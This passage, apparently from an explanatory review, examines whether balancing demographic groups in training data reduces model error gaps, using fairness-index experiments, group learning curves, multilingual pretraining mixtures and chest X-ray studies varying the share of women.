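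The researchers randomly split each altered dataset into 70% for training and 30% for testing. They trained four types of model: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and *k*-nearest neighbours. They then measured the absolute values of five gaps between groups. For attributes with more than two groups, they averaged each gap over all pairs of groups.

For each gap, the table shows the range of its correlations with the four balance indices. The acceptance rate is the share of a group that the model flags as positive, correctly or not.

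| Gap between groups in | Two sub-categories | More than two |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.01 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| True positive rate | −0.34 to −0.40 | −0.01 to −0.03 |
| False positive rate | −0.06 to −0.07 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| Share of flagged people who are actual positives | −0.35 to −0.41 | −0.02 to −0.05 |
| Share of unflagged people who are actual positives | −0.10 to −0.12 | −0.02 to −0.03 |

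The strongest of these correlations, −0.4, is moderate and means that balance accounts for about 16% of the variation in the gap. For attributes with more than two sub-categories, balance had almost no relationship with any of the gaps, and acceptance rates differed slightly more when the data was better balanced.

The researchers then looked for pairs of thresholds such that a dataset with balance above the first would produce a gap below the second. They set the gap threshold between the smallest and the average gap in their results, and read off the balance of the runs closest to it. They repeated this for every combination of index, gap and model type. To test the thresholds, they generated a second batch of altered datasets with new random draws. Both batches came from the same eight tasks, so the test doesn't show whether a threshold would hold for a new dataset.

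For sex, the balance thresholds were mostly between 0.8 and 1, or around 0.6 for the imbalance ratio, which is far stricter than the earlier thresholds. For example, a dataset with 25% women has a Gini index of 0.75 and an imbalance ratio of 0.33, so it would comfortably pass the earlier thresholds but fail these.

### What a warning is worth

A threshold gives a warning when balance falls below it. For sex, Mecati and colleagues report the following averages:

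- Accuracy was about 0.7, meaning that the warning, or its absence, was right for 70% of models.
- Precision was about 0.85, so 85% of the models with a warning did have a gap above the limit.
- Sensitivity was about 0.75, so three quarters of the models with a gap above the limit had a warning.
- Specificity was about 0.3, so only 30% of the models with a gap below the limit had no warning.

At a specificity of 0.3, a developer whose model would turn out fair still has a 70% chance of getting a warning. The researchers conclude that the thresholds respond to risk but tend to overestimate it, which they think could suit a cautious approach.

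The problem is bigger than excess caution. The high precision mostly reflects how common large gaps were in the experiment. The four averages together imply that about 84% of models had a gap above the limit, as one would expect when the limit is no higher than the average gap. For 1,000 models, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap above the limit | 630 | 210 | 840 |
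| Gap below the limit | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The gap was above the limit for 85% of the models with a warning and 81% of those without one, so a developer would learn very little from the warning. A rule that always gave a warning would be right more often. For attributes with more than two sub-categories, average sensitivity was about 0.6 and specificity about 0.35. The same calculation gives 80% with a warning and 83% without, so the warning is no use for these attributes.

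These figures are averages over many combinations, some of which did better. For sex, accuracy averaged 0.75 for gaps in true positive rate but only 0.62 for gaps in false positive rate. The choice of index made little difference.

### Combinations of sex and education

In the COMPAS data, some combinations of sub-categories were nearly empty even though each sub-category was well filled. *Measuring Imbalance on Intersectional Protected Attributes and on Target Variable* (Mecati, Torchiano and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the balance of two attributes indicates the balance of their combination. It used 29,655 of the Taiwanese credit records, divided into eight groups by sex (two categories) and education (four levels). The smallest education level, "others", had 123 people.

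They altered the balance of both attributes and fitted a linear equation that predicts the balance of the eight groups from the balances of sex and education. Adjusted R-squared, the share of variation the equation explains, was 0.94 for the Gini index, 0.88 for Shannon, 0.85 for Simpson and 0.54 for the imbalance ratio.

Much of this follows from the arithmetic. When two attributes are independent, their entropies add, so the Shannon index of the eight groups is exactly one third of the index for sex plus two thirds of the index for education. The fitted weights were 0.35 for sex and 0.53 for education. The imbalance ratio of the eight groups is the product of the two separate ratios, which a linear equation fits less well.

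The result depends on sex and education staying roughly independent. The researchers altered each attribute's distribution but did not try to empty particular combinations while keeping both attributes balanced. Suppose half the people in a dataset are men who left education after school and the other half are women with degrees. Sex and education each score a perfect 1 on every index, but two of the four combinations are empty, so the combined Gini index is 0.67 and the combined imbalance ratio is 0. An analyst therefore still has to count the people in each combination.

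Gaps by sex and by education predicted the gaps between the eight groups less well than balance by sex and by education predicted balance across those groups. Adjusted R-squared for the gaps was about 0.62 for acceptance rates and true positive rates, and 0.39 for false positive rates. A developer who checked sex and education separately could easily miss a large gap, for example between men and women with a high school education.

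The balance of the eight groups correlated weakly to moderately with the gaps between them, from −0.14 to −0.29. For sex alone, the correlation reached −0.40 for true positive rates but was close to zero for the share of unflagged people who defaulted. For education alone, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.05.

Mecati and colleagues also tried including the outcome in the groups, for example by counting women who defaulted separately from women who did not. The outcome seems relevant because a model learns to recognise defaulters from the defaulters in its data. For education, including it strengthened the link between balance and group gaps in what a prediction means, such as the share of flagged people who default. But the correlations between balance and gaps in acceptance, true positive and false positive rates became positive, at 0.10 to 0.28, so better balance went with larger gaps.

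### Gaps in rates and overall error

None of the five gaps is a difference in overall error. Acceptance rates can differ between groups even when a model makes no errors. In the hospital's data, 10% of mild patients and 40% of severe patients return, so a perfect model would flag patients at those rates, and the Turin measure would count the difference as 30 points of unfairness.

Gaps in true and false positive rates each reflect only one type of error. The researchers used absolute values, so the results also don't show which group did worse. A gap can even shrink because the model gets worse for everyone. Even a strong correlation between balance and these gaps would therefore not establish that rare groups have higher error.

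### How much of the link could be chance

The researchers split the data after altering it, so a group that was rare in the training set was equally rare in the test set. Chance alone makes the absolute gap larger when one group has few test records. Some negative correlation would therefore appear even if the balance of the training data had no effect on the model.

The effect can be large. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 people, half of them actual positives, and a model with a true positive rate of 70% for both sexes is tested on 300 of them. If each sex makes up half of the test set, the measured gap in true positive rate will average about 6 percentage points. If one sex makes up 10%, only 15 of its members are positives, and the average gap rises to about 10 points. At 4%, it is about 15 points. With a dataset of 30,000 people, the average gap would rise only from about 1 point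 to 3 as that sex's share fell from 50% to 4%.

This fits the finding that the link was much weaker in the two largest datasets. It also fits the education test, where the gaps varied more as balance fell but their average hardly changed. But the large datasets gave the model more examples of the rare sex to learn from, so test set size is not the only possible explanation for the weaker link.

Even in the large credit dataset, the correlation of −0.40 for sex could be partly or largely due to chance. When one sex makes up 1% of the records, the test set includes about 89 people of that sex, of whom about 20 defaulted. If the true positive rate were 25% for both sexes, the measured gap would still average nearly 8 points, compared with less than 2 when the sexes are equal in number.

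Resampling before the split can also put copies of the same record in both the training and the test set. To make men half of the credit records, the researchers needed about 14,800 records of men, but the dataset had only 11,760, so some men must appear more than once. A flexible model such as a random forest may then do well on test records it was trained on, which would make balanced data look better than it is.

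In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) studied how the proportions in a dataset affect six measures of unfairness. For a test set of 56 people in two groups, they listed every possible combination of right and wrong predictions, about 553 million. They then looked at how the measures were distributed at different group sizes and shares of positives.

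When one group had only two of the 56 people, four of the six measures were undefined in most cases. A true positive rate, for example, cannot be calculated for a group with no positives. The Turin studies recorded undefined gaps between groups as missing. In their dataset of 303 heart patients, a sex that made up 1% of the records would have had about one person in the test set, so many of the gaps between the sexes would have been impossible to calculate.

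Apart from the undefined values, group size made almost no difference to the distribution of gaps in true positive rate, because Brzezinski and colleagues treated every combination of predictions as equally likely. Under that assumption, a group of 28 was as likely as a group of two to have a true positive rate near 0 or 1. In a real test, the measured rate tends to get closer to the true rate as the group grows. Their calculation therefore doesn't measure the noise in small groups, so the result doesn't contradict the explanation by chance.

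Their second experiment is more informative. They drew sets of 1,100 people from the Adult census data, kept high earners at half of each set, and varied the share of women from 1% to 99%. They trained six types of model, with 50 random splits for each set. The measured gaps depended much less on the share of women than on the share of high earners, which they varied separately.

Brzezinski and colleagues kept the sign of each gap, so chance differences mostly cancel in the average over 50 splits. Those differences could not cancel in the Turin results, which used absolute values. The comparison suggests that taking absolute values could account for a good part of the Turin correlations, although it rests on a single dataset.

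Separating the two explanations requires keeping the test set fixed while changing the training data. Asudeh and colleagues did this on a small scale by testing on the same 20 Hispanic women while varying how many other Hispanic women were in the training data. The measured accuracy was noisy, but the noise did not grow as the group became rarer in training.

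## How a group's error falls as its examples are added

A balance index describes a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it. A learning curve tracks a model's error as its training set grows, so it can show how much more records would reduce a group's error. Rolf, Worledge, Recht and Jordan proposed a learning curve for individual groups in 2021. They fitted it by training many models on datasets that differed in total size and in *allocation*, the share of a training set that comes from a given group.

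### The curve for one group

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried the same curve on their own data. With slightly simpler symbols than theirs, it is:

error = σ² × g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here g is the number of training records from the group, and n is the size of the whole training set. Researchers estimate the other values separately for each group:

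- σ² sets how much error comes from a shortage of the group's own records, and p sets how quickly that error shrinks as the group grows.
- τ² and q do the same for the training set as a whole. Records of other groups count here, because some of what a model learns from them also applies to this group.
- δ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose σ² is 1, p is 0.5, the floor is fixed at 0.20 and the total size has no effect. With 100 records from the group, the part of the error that depends on the group's own count is 100^(−0.5) = 0.10, so the error is 0.30. With 400 records, that part halves to 0.05 and the error is 0.25. Halving it again takes 1,600 records. Each halving takes four times as many records when p is 0.5, twice as many when p is 1, and 16 times as many when p is 0.25.

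The total-count part matters when a team can choose whose records to add. Of the invented hospital's 900 patients, 150 are moderately ill. If σ² and τ² are both 1 and p and q are both 0.5, adding 450 moderately ill patients lowers that group's error by 4.7 percentage points, while adding 450 mildly ill patients lowers it by only 0.6 points.

The formula fails when a group is absent from the training data, because g^(−p) grows without limit as g approaches zero, while real error can't exceed 100%. In the COMPAS experiment, the model's predictions were correct for 39% of women of "other races" even though its training data included none of them.

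### Dividing a fixed budget between two groups

According to Alloula and colleagues, performance on every group in the 2021 experiments improved to some extent as that group's share of the training data increased. The best split varied between datasets and tasks and was not always equal.

Suppose a team can collect 1,000 records and has to divide them between groups A and B. The split affects only the own-count part of each group's error, not the total-count part or the floor.

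The average error across the population is lowest when moving one more record from either group to the other would no longer help. What a group gains from one more record is the slope of its curve, σ² × p × g^(−p−1). Its contribution to the average is that slope times the group's share of the population, w. If p is the same for both groups, the two contributions are equal when:

g_A / g_B = (w_A × σ_A² / (w_B × σ_B²))^(1/(p + 1))

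If group A is 10% of the population, σ² is 1 for both groups and p is 0.5, this ratio is (1/9)^(2/3), or about 0.23. Group A should then get about 19% of the records, which is nearly twice its share of the population but far less than the 50% it would get in an equal split. The table shows the own-count part of the error for three ways of dividing the 1,000 records.

| Allocation to group A | Group A | Group B | Population average |
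|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| 19% | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| 50% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Compared with the 19% allocation, equal shares raise the average error by about 0.6 percentage points and lower group A's error by about 2.8 points. A team could reasonably accept that trade, which means giving group A more weight than its 10% share of the population.

The best split can be unequal even when the groups are equally common. If each group is half of the population but σ² is twice as large for group A, group A should get 61% of the records. If adding records from one group doesn't reduce its error, taking all the records from the other group gives the lowest average error.

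*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) derives a similar rule, which gives more of the sampling budget to groups that the decision-maker weights more heavily and to groups with noisier estimates. This rule parallels Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for surveys, which divides the budget in proportion to each group's share of the population times the standard deviation of its outcomes.

The floors don't affect which division of records minimises average error, but they strongly affect which one minimises the error of the worst-off group. Suppose group A has a floor of 0.20 and group B a floor of 0.10, with σ² and p as before. Equal shares give errors of about 0.245 and 0.145. To minimise the higher of the two errors, the team would have to give group A about 943 of the 1,000 records, beyond which group B would become the worse-off group. Both errors would then be about 0.233, so compared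 with equal shares, group A's error would fall by 1.2 percentage points while group B's would rise by nearly nine.

### Noise, bias and variance

Error floors can differ between groups for several reasons, and the curve doesn't show which applies. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts. The definitions involve training the same type of model many times, each time on a new random sample from the population.

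- *Noise* is the error that the best possible predictor would still make with the recorded variables.
- *Bias* is the error that arises when the model's typical prediction, meaning the majority vote or average over all those samples, differs from the best possible prediction.
- *Variance* is the error that arises when a model trained on one particular sample departs from the typical prediction.

The gap in error between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. These differences can offset each other, so two groups with the same error may still need different remedies. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, Chen and colleagues count variance as negative wherever the typical prediction is not the best one, because a model that departs from the typical prediction does better there.

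Adding records mainly reduces variance, while reducing noise requires new variables. Suppose the hospital's severely ill patients all look alike in its records and 40% of them return. The best available prediction is that none will return, which is wrong for 40% of them however many records the hospital collects. Suppose also that half of these patients live alone, and that 70% of those who live alone return, compared with 10% of the others. If the hospital records who lives alone, the lowest possible error falls from 40% to 20% with the same number of patients.

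Reducing bias requires a different type of model. A straight line can follow a curved relationship only over a short range, so a linear model might suit a group aged 20 to 40 and fail on one aged 20 to 90. Chen and colleagues prove that if the groups differ in noise, no model can close the gap without new information or an increase in bias or variance. Methods that force a model to have equal error rates usually increase bias or variance and make its predictions worse for one group.

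Learning curves help tell these cases apart. Chen and colleagues fit each group's error with a power law plus a floor, much like the 2021 curve without its total-count term. The power-law term, which falls as examples are added, mostly reflects variance, while the floor combines noise with any bias that would remain with unlimited data. Collecting more records should close the gap between two groups if their curves approach the same floor, but some of the gap will remain if the floors differ.

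To find out whether a difference between groups' error floors comes from bias, a team can train another type of model on the same data. Noise is the same for both models, so once the team accounts for variance, any change in the difference comes from bias.

### Gaps that more data would and would not close

Chen and colleagues applied this to the Adult census data, in which 33% of people are women. They trained a random forest to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, without using sex as an input. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men.

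Men had a higher overall error than women, although men made up two thirds of the data. This is probably largely because 30% of the men earned more than $50,000, compared with 10% of the women, which makes women's incomes easier to guess.

The researchers then trained the model on samples of different sizes, with 50 trials at each size. The gap in missed high earners fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Based on the fitted curves, unlimited census records of the same kind would reduce this gap from 6 percentage points on the full dataset to about 4, but would leave the gap in false positive rates at about 8 points. These estimates are rough because the margin of error on the share of high-earning women missed was 6.4 points either way.

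Noise may explain some of what remains. A nearest-neighbour method, which checks whether similar people have different outcomes, estimated noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another method gave overlapping ranges for men and women. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, a much larger gap than in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, which would add a new variable rather than more records.

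The second dataset consists of 13,244 book reviews from Goodreads, 18% of them about books by women. A random forest predicted each review's rating from its text, with a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted floors were almost identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that more reviews could close the gap. The floors themselves are hard to believe, because they imply that enough data would make ratings almost perfectly predictable from the text.

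A more direct test supports the same conclusion. This time the researchers used a linear regression. They kept 1,939 reviews of books by men in the training set and varied the number of reviews of books by women from a tenth of that to an equal number. As they added reviews of books by women, the error on those books fell steadily and ended far below the error on books by men. Equal error would therefore have required fewer reviews of books by women than of books by men.

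In the third case, more data helped overall but not for cancer patients. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III from their clinical notes. Hispanic patients, about 3% of the data, had the lowest error, even though white patients made up 71%. Error fell in every group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps between groups narrowed. Among patients whose notes were mostly about cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients in the "other" category. The 12% figure must be based on very few people, since the whole dataset has only 832 Hispanic patients. The learning curves for cancer patients suggested that a larger training set would not reduce their error rates, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed patient histories.

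In the income and intensive care experiments, researchers enlarged the whole training set and kept the mix of groups the same, so the curves can't show whether a group benefited from its own added records or from those of other groups. In the book review test and the 2021 experiments, researchers also changed the mix, so the two effects can be separated.

### Unstable fits in small groups

For a small group, we can measure only a short stretch of the curve, where very different curves can look the same. The table compares the earlier example (floor 0.20, p = 0.5) with another curve (floor 0.15, p = 0.29).

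| Records from the group | Error with a floor of 0.20 | Error with a floor of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 200 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| 400 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 100,000 | 0.203 | 0.170 |

Between 100 and 400 training records, the curves differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Measuring an error rate that precisely takes more than 200,000 test records, which no team will have for a group with 400 training records. But more data can lower the remaining error by at most 5 percentage points if the floor is 0.20, and by at most 10 if it is 0.15.

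Alloula and colleagues ran into this problem when they followed the 2021 procedure on chest X-rays. The fitted values changed a lot with small changes in the method or in which results they included, a difficulty Rolf and colleagues had also reported. For frontal X-rays, the estimate of p was 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Halving the own-count part takes about 14 times as many images if p is 0.26, but about three times as many if p is 0.60, one standard deviation higher. The estimated floor was 0, with a standard deviation of 1.6, which is several times the floors of 0.30 and 0.35 they estimated for women and men in the same data.

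Some groups also have no curve to fit. A patient's sex made almost no difference to how the X-ray model responded to allocation, so the estimates of σ and τ for women and men were close to arbitrary. Alloula and colleagues fitted straight lines instead, which show only whether error changes with allocation and roughly by how much. They attribute the differences between groups to the distance between the model's internal representations of those groups.

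Even in ideal conditions, Chen and colleagues could not reliably estimate error floors by extrapolating the curves. They generated artificial data with known noise and trained models on between 32 and 131,072 examples, repeating the training 200 times at each size for decision trees.

A fitted curve is therefore more useful for estimating the effect of adding the next few hundred records than for calculating a floor or an exact allocation. Alloula and colleagues warn that a precise recommendation, such as 35% women and 65% men, would probably be unreliable. However, the exact allocation has little effect on average error. In the example with 1,000 records, giving group A 10% of the records instead of the ideal 19% raised average error by only about 0.1 points.

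### Languages in large pretrained models

Large pretrained models learn from large collections of text or images before anyone adapts them to a task. Languages are a natural case for studying how developers divide training data among groups, because they choose how much text from each language to include.

*Language Exposure Matters* (2026) describes small language models trained on different mixtures of English, Dutch and Chinese. Before fine-tuning, each language's share of the training text accounted for about half of the variation in the models' scores in that language. After fine-tuning on the test tasks, it accounted for 37% in English and Dutch and 14% in Chinese. Across many more languages, *ALEE* (2026) found that models that turn text into numerical representations tend to be more accurate in languages with more pretraining text. The study used each language's size in one public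 web collection as a proxy for the amount of text the models had learned from.

A language's share of the training data and its amount of text usually move together, so such correlations can't show which one matters. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separated them by keeping 90 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of non-English text and adding English until the total reached 225 billion. The share of non-English text fell to 40%, but performance in the other languages did not suffer. The 2021 curve would predict this, since those languages kept all their examples. The result is also evidence against using equal shares as a benchmark, at least when every language already has plenty of text.

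The curve is worse at describing how languages affect each other. Its total-count part can only fall as the training set grows, so it assumes that adding other groups never raises a group's error. *ATLAS* (2025) measured the effects of 38 languages on one another and found that some help each other and others interfere. Adding languages can raise the error on each one when the model is too small to learn them all. The study also found diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili once the models had to reuse the same text. Copying a scarce group's records to fill a quota should therefore help less than adding the same number of new records.

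*Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) presents a formula for dividing a pretraining budget among languages that accounts for their effects on one another. Its predictions matched the measured error well in training runs of up to a trillion tokens, but were less accurate below 25 billion tokens because those effects were unstable.

### Rare concepts and rare facts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 4,029 concepts, such as types of animal and everyday objects, in 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. They counted a training image towards a concept only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic image tagger detected it. Accuracy rose by the same amount each time the count grew tenfold. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 images of a concept adds five points of accuracy, the next five points take another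 9,000 images and the five after that another 90,000.

A model might do better on common concepts simply because its training data is more likely to include near-copies of the test images. When the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and trained a model on the rest, the trend persisted. It is still a correlation across concepts, and rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as a close resemblance to more common ones.

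How rarely a combination appears in training may matter less than how rarely its parts appear. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP, a family of models that match images to captions, on combinations of objects that never occurred together in training. How often each object appeared in training predicted how well the models handled the new combinations. A combination of demographic attributes with no training examples may likewise do little harm if the model can predict the outcome from each attribute separately. This did not hold for Hispanic women in the COMPAS experiment.

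Language models show a similar pattern with facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on a question rose with the number of training documents that mentioned its subject. The paper combines this frequency with model size in one formula to predict how well a model recalls facts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared the least popular fifth of facts with the most popular fifth. It found that models had stored nearly as large a proportion of the rare facts but were much worse at recalling them when asked directly. This is evidence against the usual explanation that models fail to store rare facts. For these models, a low number of examples still predicts more errors, but better methods of recall may reduce those errors with less effort than adding examples.

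## Changing the share of women in chest X-ray training data

Researchers can directly test whether a group's share of the training data affects a model's error on that group by varying the share while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Chest X-rays suit this experiment because large public collections record each patient's sex. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, found that models did worse on whichever sex was scarce in training. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two X-ray collections and found that, for some diseases, models did better on one sex regardless of the ratio of women to men in the training data.

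Both teams measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Training on one sex and testing on the other

The NIH collection has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and 43.5% of the images show women. CheXpert has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, and about 40% of the patients are women. In both datasets, software extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports.

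Larrazabal and colleagues trained neural networks on sets in which women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images. Each split had 48,568 images for the NIH dataset and 27,147 for CheXpert. They used the same number of cases of each disease for women and men, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women did, and models trained only on women did worse on men than those trained only on men. When a sex made up 25% of the training images, average AUC on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Raising its share from 50% to 100% doubled the number of images from that sex but made no significant difference. The main pattern held for both collections and three types of network.

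These results compare performance on the same sex under different training sets. Whether models do equally well on women and men is a separate question. Suppose that as the share of women in the training data rises from 0% to 100%, the AUC for women rises from 0.80 to 0.84 and the AUC for men falls from 0.90 to 0.86. Each sex would benefit from making up a larger share of the training data, but the model would still do worse on women at every share.

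Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) point out in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that something like this happened in the 2020 experiment. For pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse) and pleural thickening, models did worse on women than on men even when all the training images showed women. They found no disease that clearly showed the reverse. One possible reason is that breast tissue partly obscures the lungs in an X-ray.

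### One image per patient

Weng and colleagues set out to test the breast tissue explanation. They also worried that a few patients could dominate training, since one patient in the NIH collection had 184 images. Labels for frequently scanned patients might also be less reliable, because the software could misread "no change from previous" in a report as "no finding".

The researchers therefore used one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease if the patient had such an image. Women made up 0, 50 or 100% of the training set. The researchers trained a separate model for each disease, used ten random splits, and tested on equal numbers of women and men.

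For the six diseases that both collections label, the sex a model trained on did not, in most cases, determine which sex it did better on, so the training mix cannot be the only cause of the performance gap. With pneumothorax in the NIH data, models did better on men at every share of women, including when they had trained only on women. In CheXpert, they did better on women. Alloula and colleagues cite this study among those in which performance on women sometimes stayed flat or fell as their share rose.

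Weng and colleagues still found that the share of women in the training data affected performance, strongly for some diseases. They object to treating it as the full explanation for the gap between women and men, so the two experiments conflict less than they first appear.

To test the effect of breast tissue, the researchers cut off the lower two fifths of every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. Anatomy also does not easily explain the reversal between collections, because it should have much the same effect in both.

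The researchers also trained pneumothorax models on one collection, with 50% women, and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only when they tested on NIH images, whichever collection they had used for training. Because the gap depends so heavily on the test images, adding women to the training set would probably not remove it.

### How the two designs differ

| | 2020 experiment | 2023 experiment |
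|---|---|---|
| Share of women in training | 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | 0, 50 and 100% |
| Random splits | 20 | 10 |
| Images per patient | No limit | One, showing the disease if possible |
| Disease frequency | Same number of cases for each sex | As found in each sex |
| Models | One for all diseases | One for each disease |
| Test images | Women and men tested separately | Equal numbers of women and men, with the same images at every share |

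Weng and colleagues compared two ways of selecting images for three diseases. AUC was considerably higher when they preferred images with the disease than when they picked one image per patient at random. They see this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong. But preferring diseased images also makes the task easier, because every image without the disease then comes from a patient with no record of it. Random selection includes images taken before or after a patient was ill, which may be harder to classify.

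They also tried the 2020 setup, with all of each patient's images. This changed the number of images per patient, the training set size and the number of diseases per model at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Neither team tested the effect of disease frequency separately. It could matter because replacing men's images with women's may also change how many cases the model learns from. In MIMIC-CXR, a third collection of chest X-rays, Alloula and colleagues report fluid around the lungs in 25% of men's images and 20% of women's. At those rates, replacing 10,000 images of men with 10,000 of women would cut the number of cases from 2,500 to 2,000, which could hide some of the benefit women get from making up a larger share of the data. The 2020 experiment avoided this problem by giving both sexes the same number of cases.

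The 2020 results are probably less certain than they appear. Images of the same patient are not independent evidence, and the 20 splits reuse the same patients, so significance tests that assume independence produce too many false positives. Still, the pattern recurred across two collections and three types of network, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 2023 experiment used the same test images at every share of women, which removed one source of noise, but its smaller training sets and ten splits made small effects easier to miss.

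### Chest drains as a cause of the gap

A follow-up study, *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024), found that chest drains were a more likely cause of the pneumothorax gap. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting one of these tubes. Because the drain is visible on an X-ray, a model can learn to recognise it instead of the disease, which researchers call *shortcut learning*. Models gave higher scores for pneumothorax when a drain was present, for both sexes and whether or not the patient had the disease.

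In the CheXpert images with labels for drains, 50.5% of men and 50.2% of women with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without pneumothorax. A model that detected pneumothorax from drains alone would have an AUC of (1 + share of cases with a drain − share of non-cases with a drain) / 2. This is (1 + 0.505 − 0.230) / 2 = 0.64 for men and (1 + 0.502 − 0.147) / 2 = 0.68 for women, so relying on drains would make the model perform better on women.

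In the NIH data, drains were present in 49.5% of men's pneumothorax cases and 42.8% of women's. If drains were equally common among men and women without the disease, a model that used drains as a shortcut would perform better on men. This could explain why the gap reversed between the two collections.

Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation on CheXpert by making drains equally common among the women and men in the test set. For models trained on equal numbers of women and men, the gap was highly significant before this change (p < 0.001) but not significant after it (p > 0.1). The evidence is limited because only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, some from non-experts, and a real gap can be non-significant in a small test set. The researchers suspected that models used heart-monitor wires as a similar shortcut for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, but they did not repeat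 the balancing test for it.

### A smaller effect in pretrained models

Alloula and colleagues varied the share of women in MIMIC-CXR in steps of 10 percentage points, with nine runs at each step. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of people with and without the disease whom the model classifies correctly. Raising a sex's share from 0% to 100% barely changed balanced accuracy on that sex, improving it by about 0.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across runs. The same change in the share of frontal or side-view X-rays improved balanced accuracy on that view by 3.4 points.

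This doesn't refute the 2020 result. Before the researchers varied the share of women, their models had already trained on 33,237 images from the same collection, about half of them of women. Even a model given no images of women at the second stage had already trained on about 16,000 of them. The networks in the 2020 experiment were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, so those given an all-male training set had trained on no X-rays of women.

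The result is still useful to a hospital that adapts an existing X-ray model to its own patients. The hospital may gain little by balancing the sexes in its own data if the original training set included plenty of women and men.

### Scans of organs and images of skin

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, ran a similar experiment with models that outline the kidneys, liver and pancreas on abdominal CT scans. They used two public datasets, TotalSegmentator and AMOS, with 1,582 patients in total. They trained separate models on women and on men, with training sets of equal size, and tested each model on both sexes. They did the same for patients under 50 and over 70. The main measure was the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the human one exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap.

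In both TotalSegmentator and AMOS, models trained only on men scored higher on women's left kidneys than models trained only on women. The scores were 0.95 and 0.92 in TotalSegmentator. In AMOS they were 0.97 and 0.96, a smaller but statistically significant difference. On men's left kidneys in TotalSegmentator, the model trained on men scored 0.96 and the model trained on women scored 0.90.

Čevora and colleagues suggest that the model learned more from the men's scans because they were more varied. The standard deviation of left kidney volume in TotalSegmentator was 80 ml for men and 69 ml for women. Their results by age fit this explanation less well. In both datasets, models outlined the left kidneys of patients under 50 better after training on patients over 70, although kidney volume varied less among the older patients. Volume is only one aspect of variety, so the explanation could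 still be right, but variation in kidney volume doesn't reliably predict which training set works better.

Studies of skin images also disagree about how the sex ratio in training data affects performance. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) found no significant effect, but its neural network did significantly better on men. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), models trained on both sexes did better on men regardless of the percentage of women, while the standard model did better on women when trained only on women. Alloula and colleagues found a clearer effect when they retrained all layers of a skin lesion model. Balanced accuracy on a given sex rose by about 6 points as that sex's share of the training data went from 0% to 100%.

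### Inferring error from the share of women

Most developers know only the mix of patients in one dataset and how well one model performs on each sex. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women on CheXpert, and links the gap to the dataset being 65.6% male. This is only a hypothesis, because the study did not vary the share of women. Chest drains, label errors or differences in illness could also cause the gap.

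Men are also the majority in the NIH collection, but *CLARiTy* (2025) tested two versions of a newer model on 25,595 NIH images and found that AUCs for women and men differed by at most 0.003. A low share of women is therefore a good reason to test a model separately on women, but weak evidence that it will do worse on them than on men. It is stronger evidence that more images of women would help when the training data contain very few, as in the 2020 experiment.

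Error rates can also differ between women and men when the AUCs are equal. The AUC measures how well a model ranks images within each sex, but a hospital also needs a threshold for flagging patients. If one sex gets higher scores overall, a shared threshold will produce more false alarms in that group.

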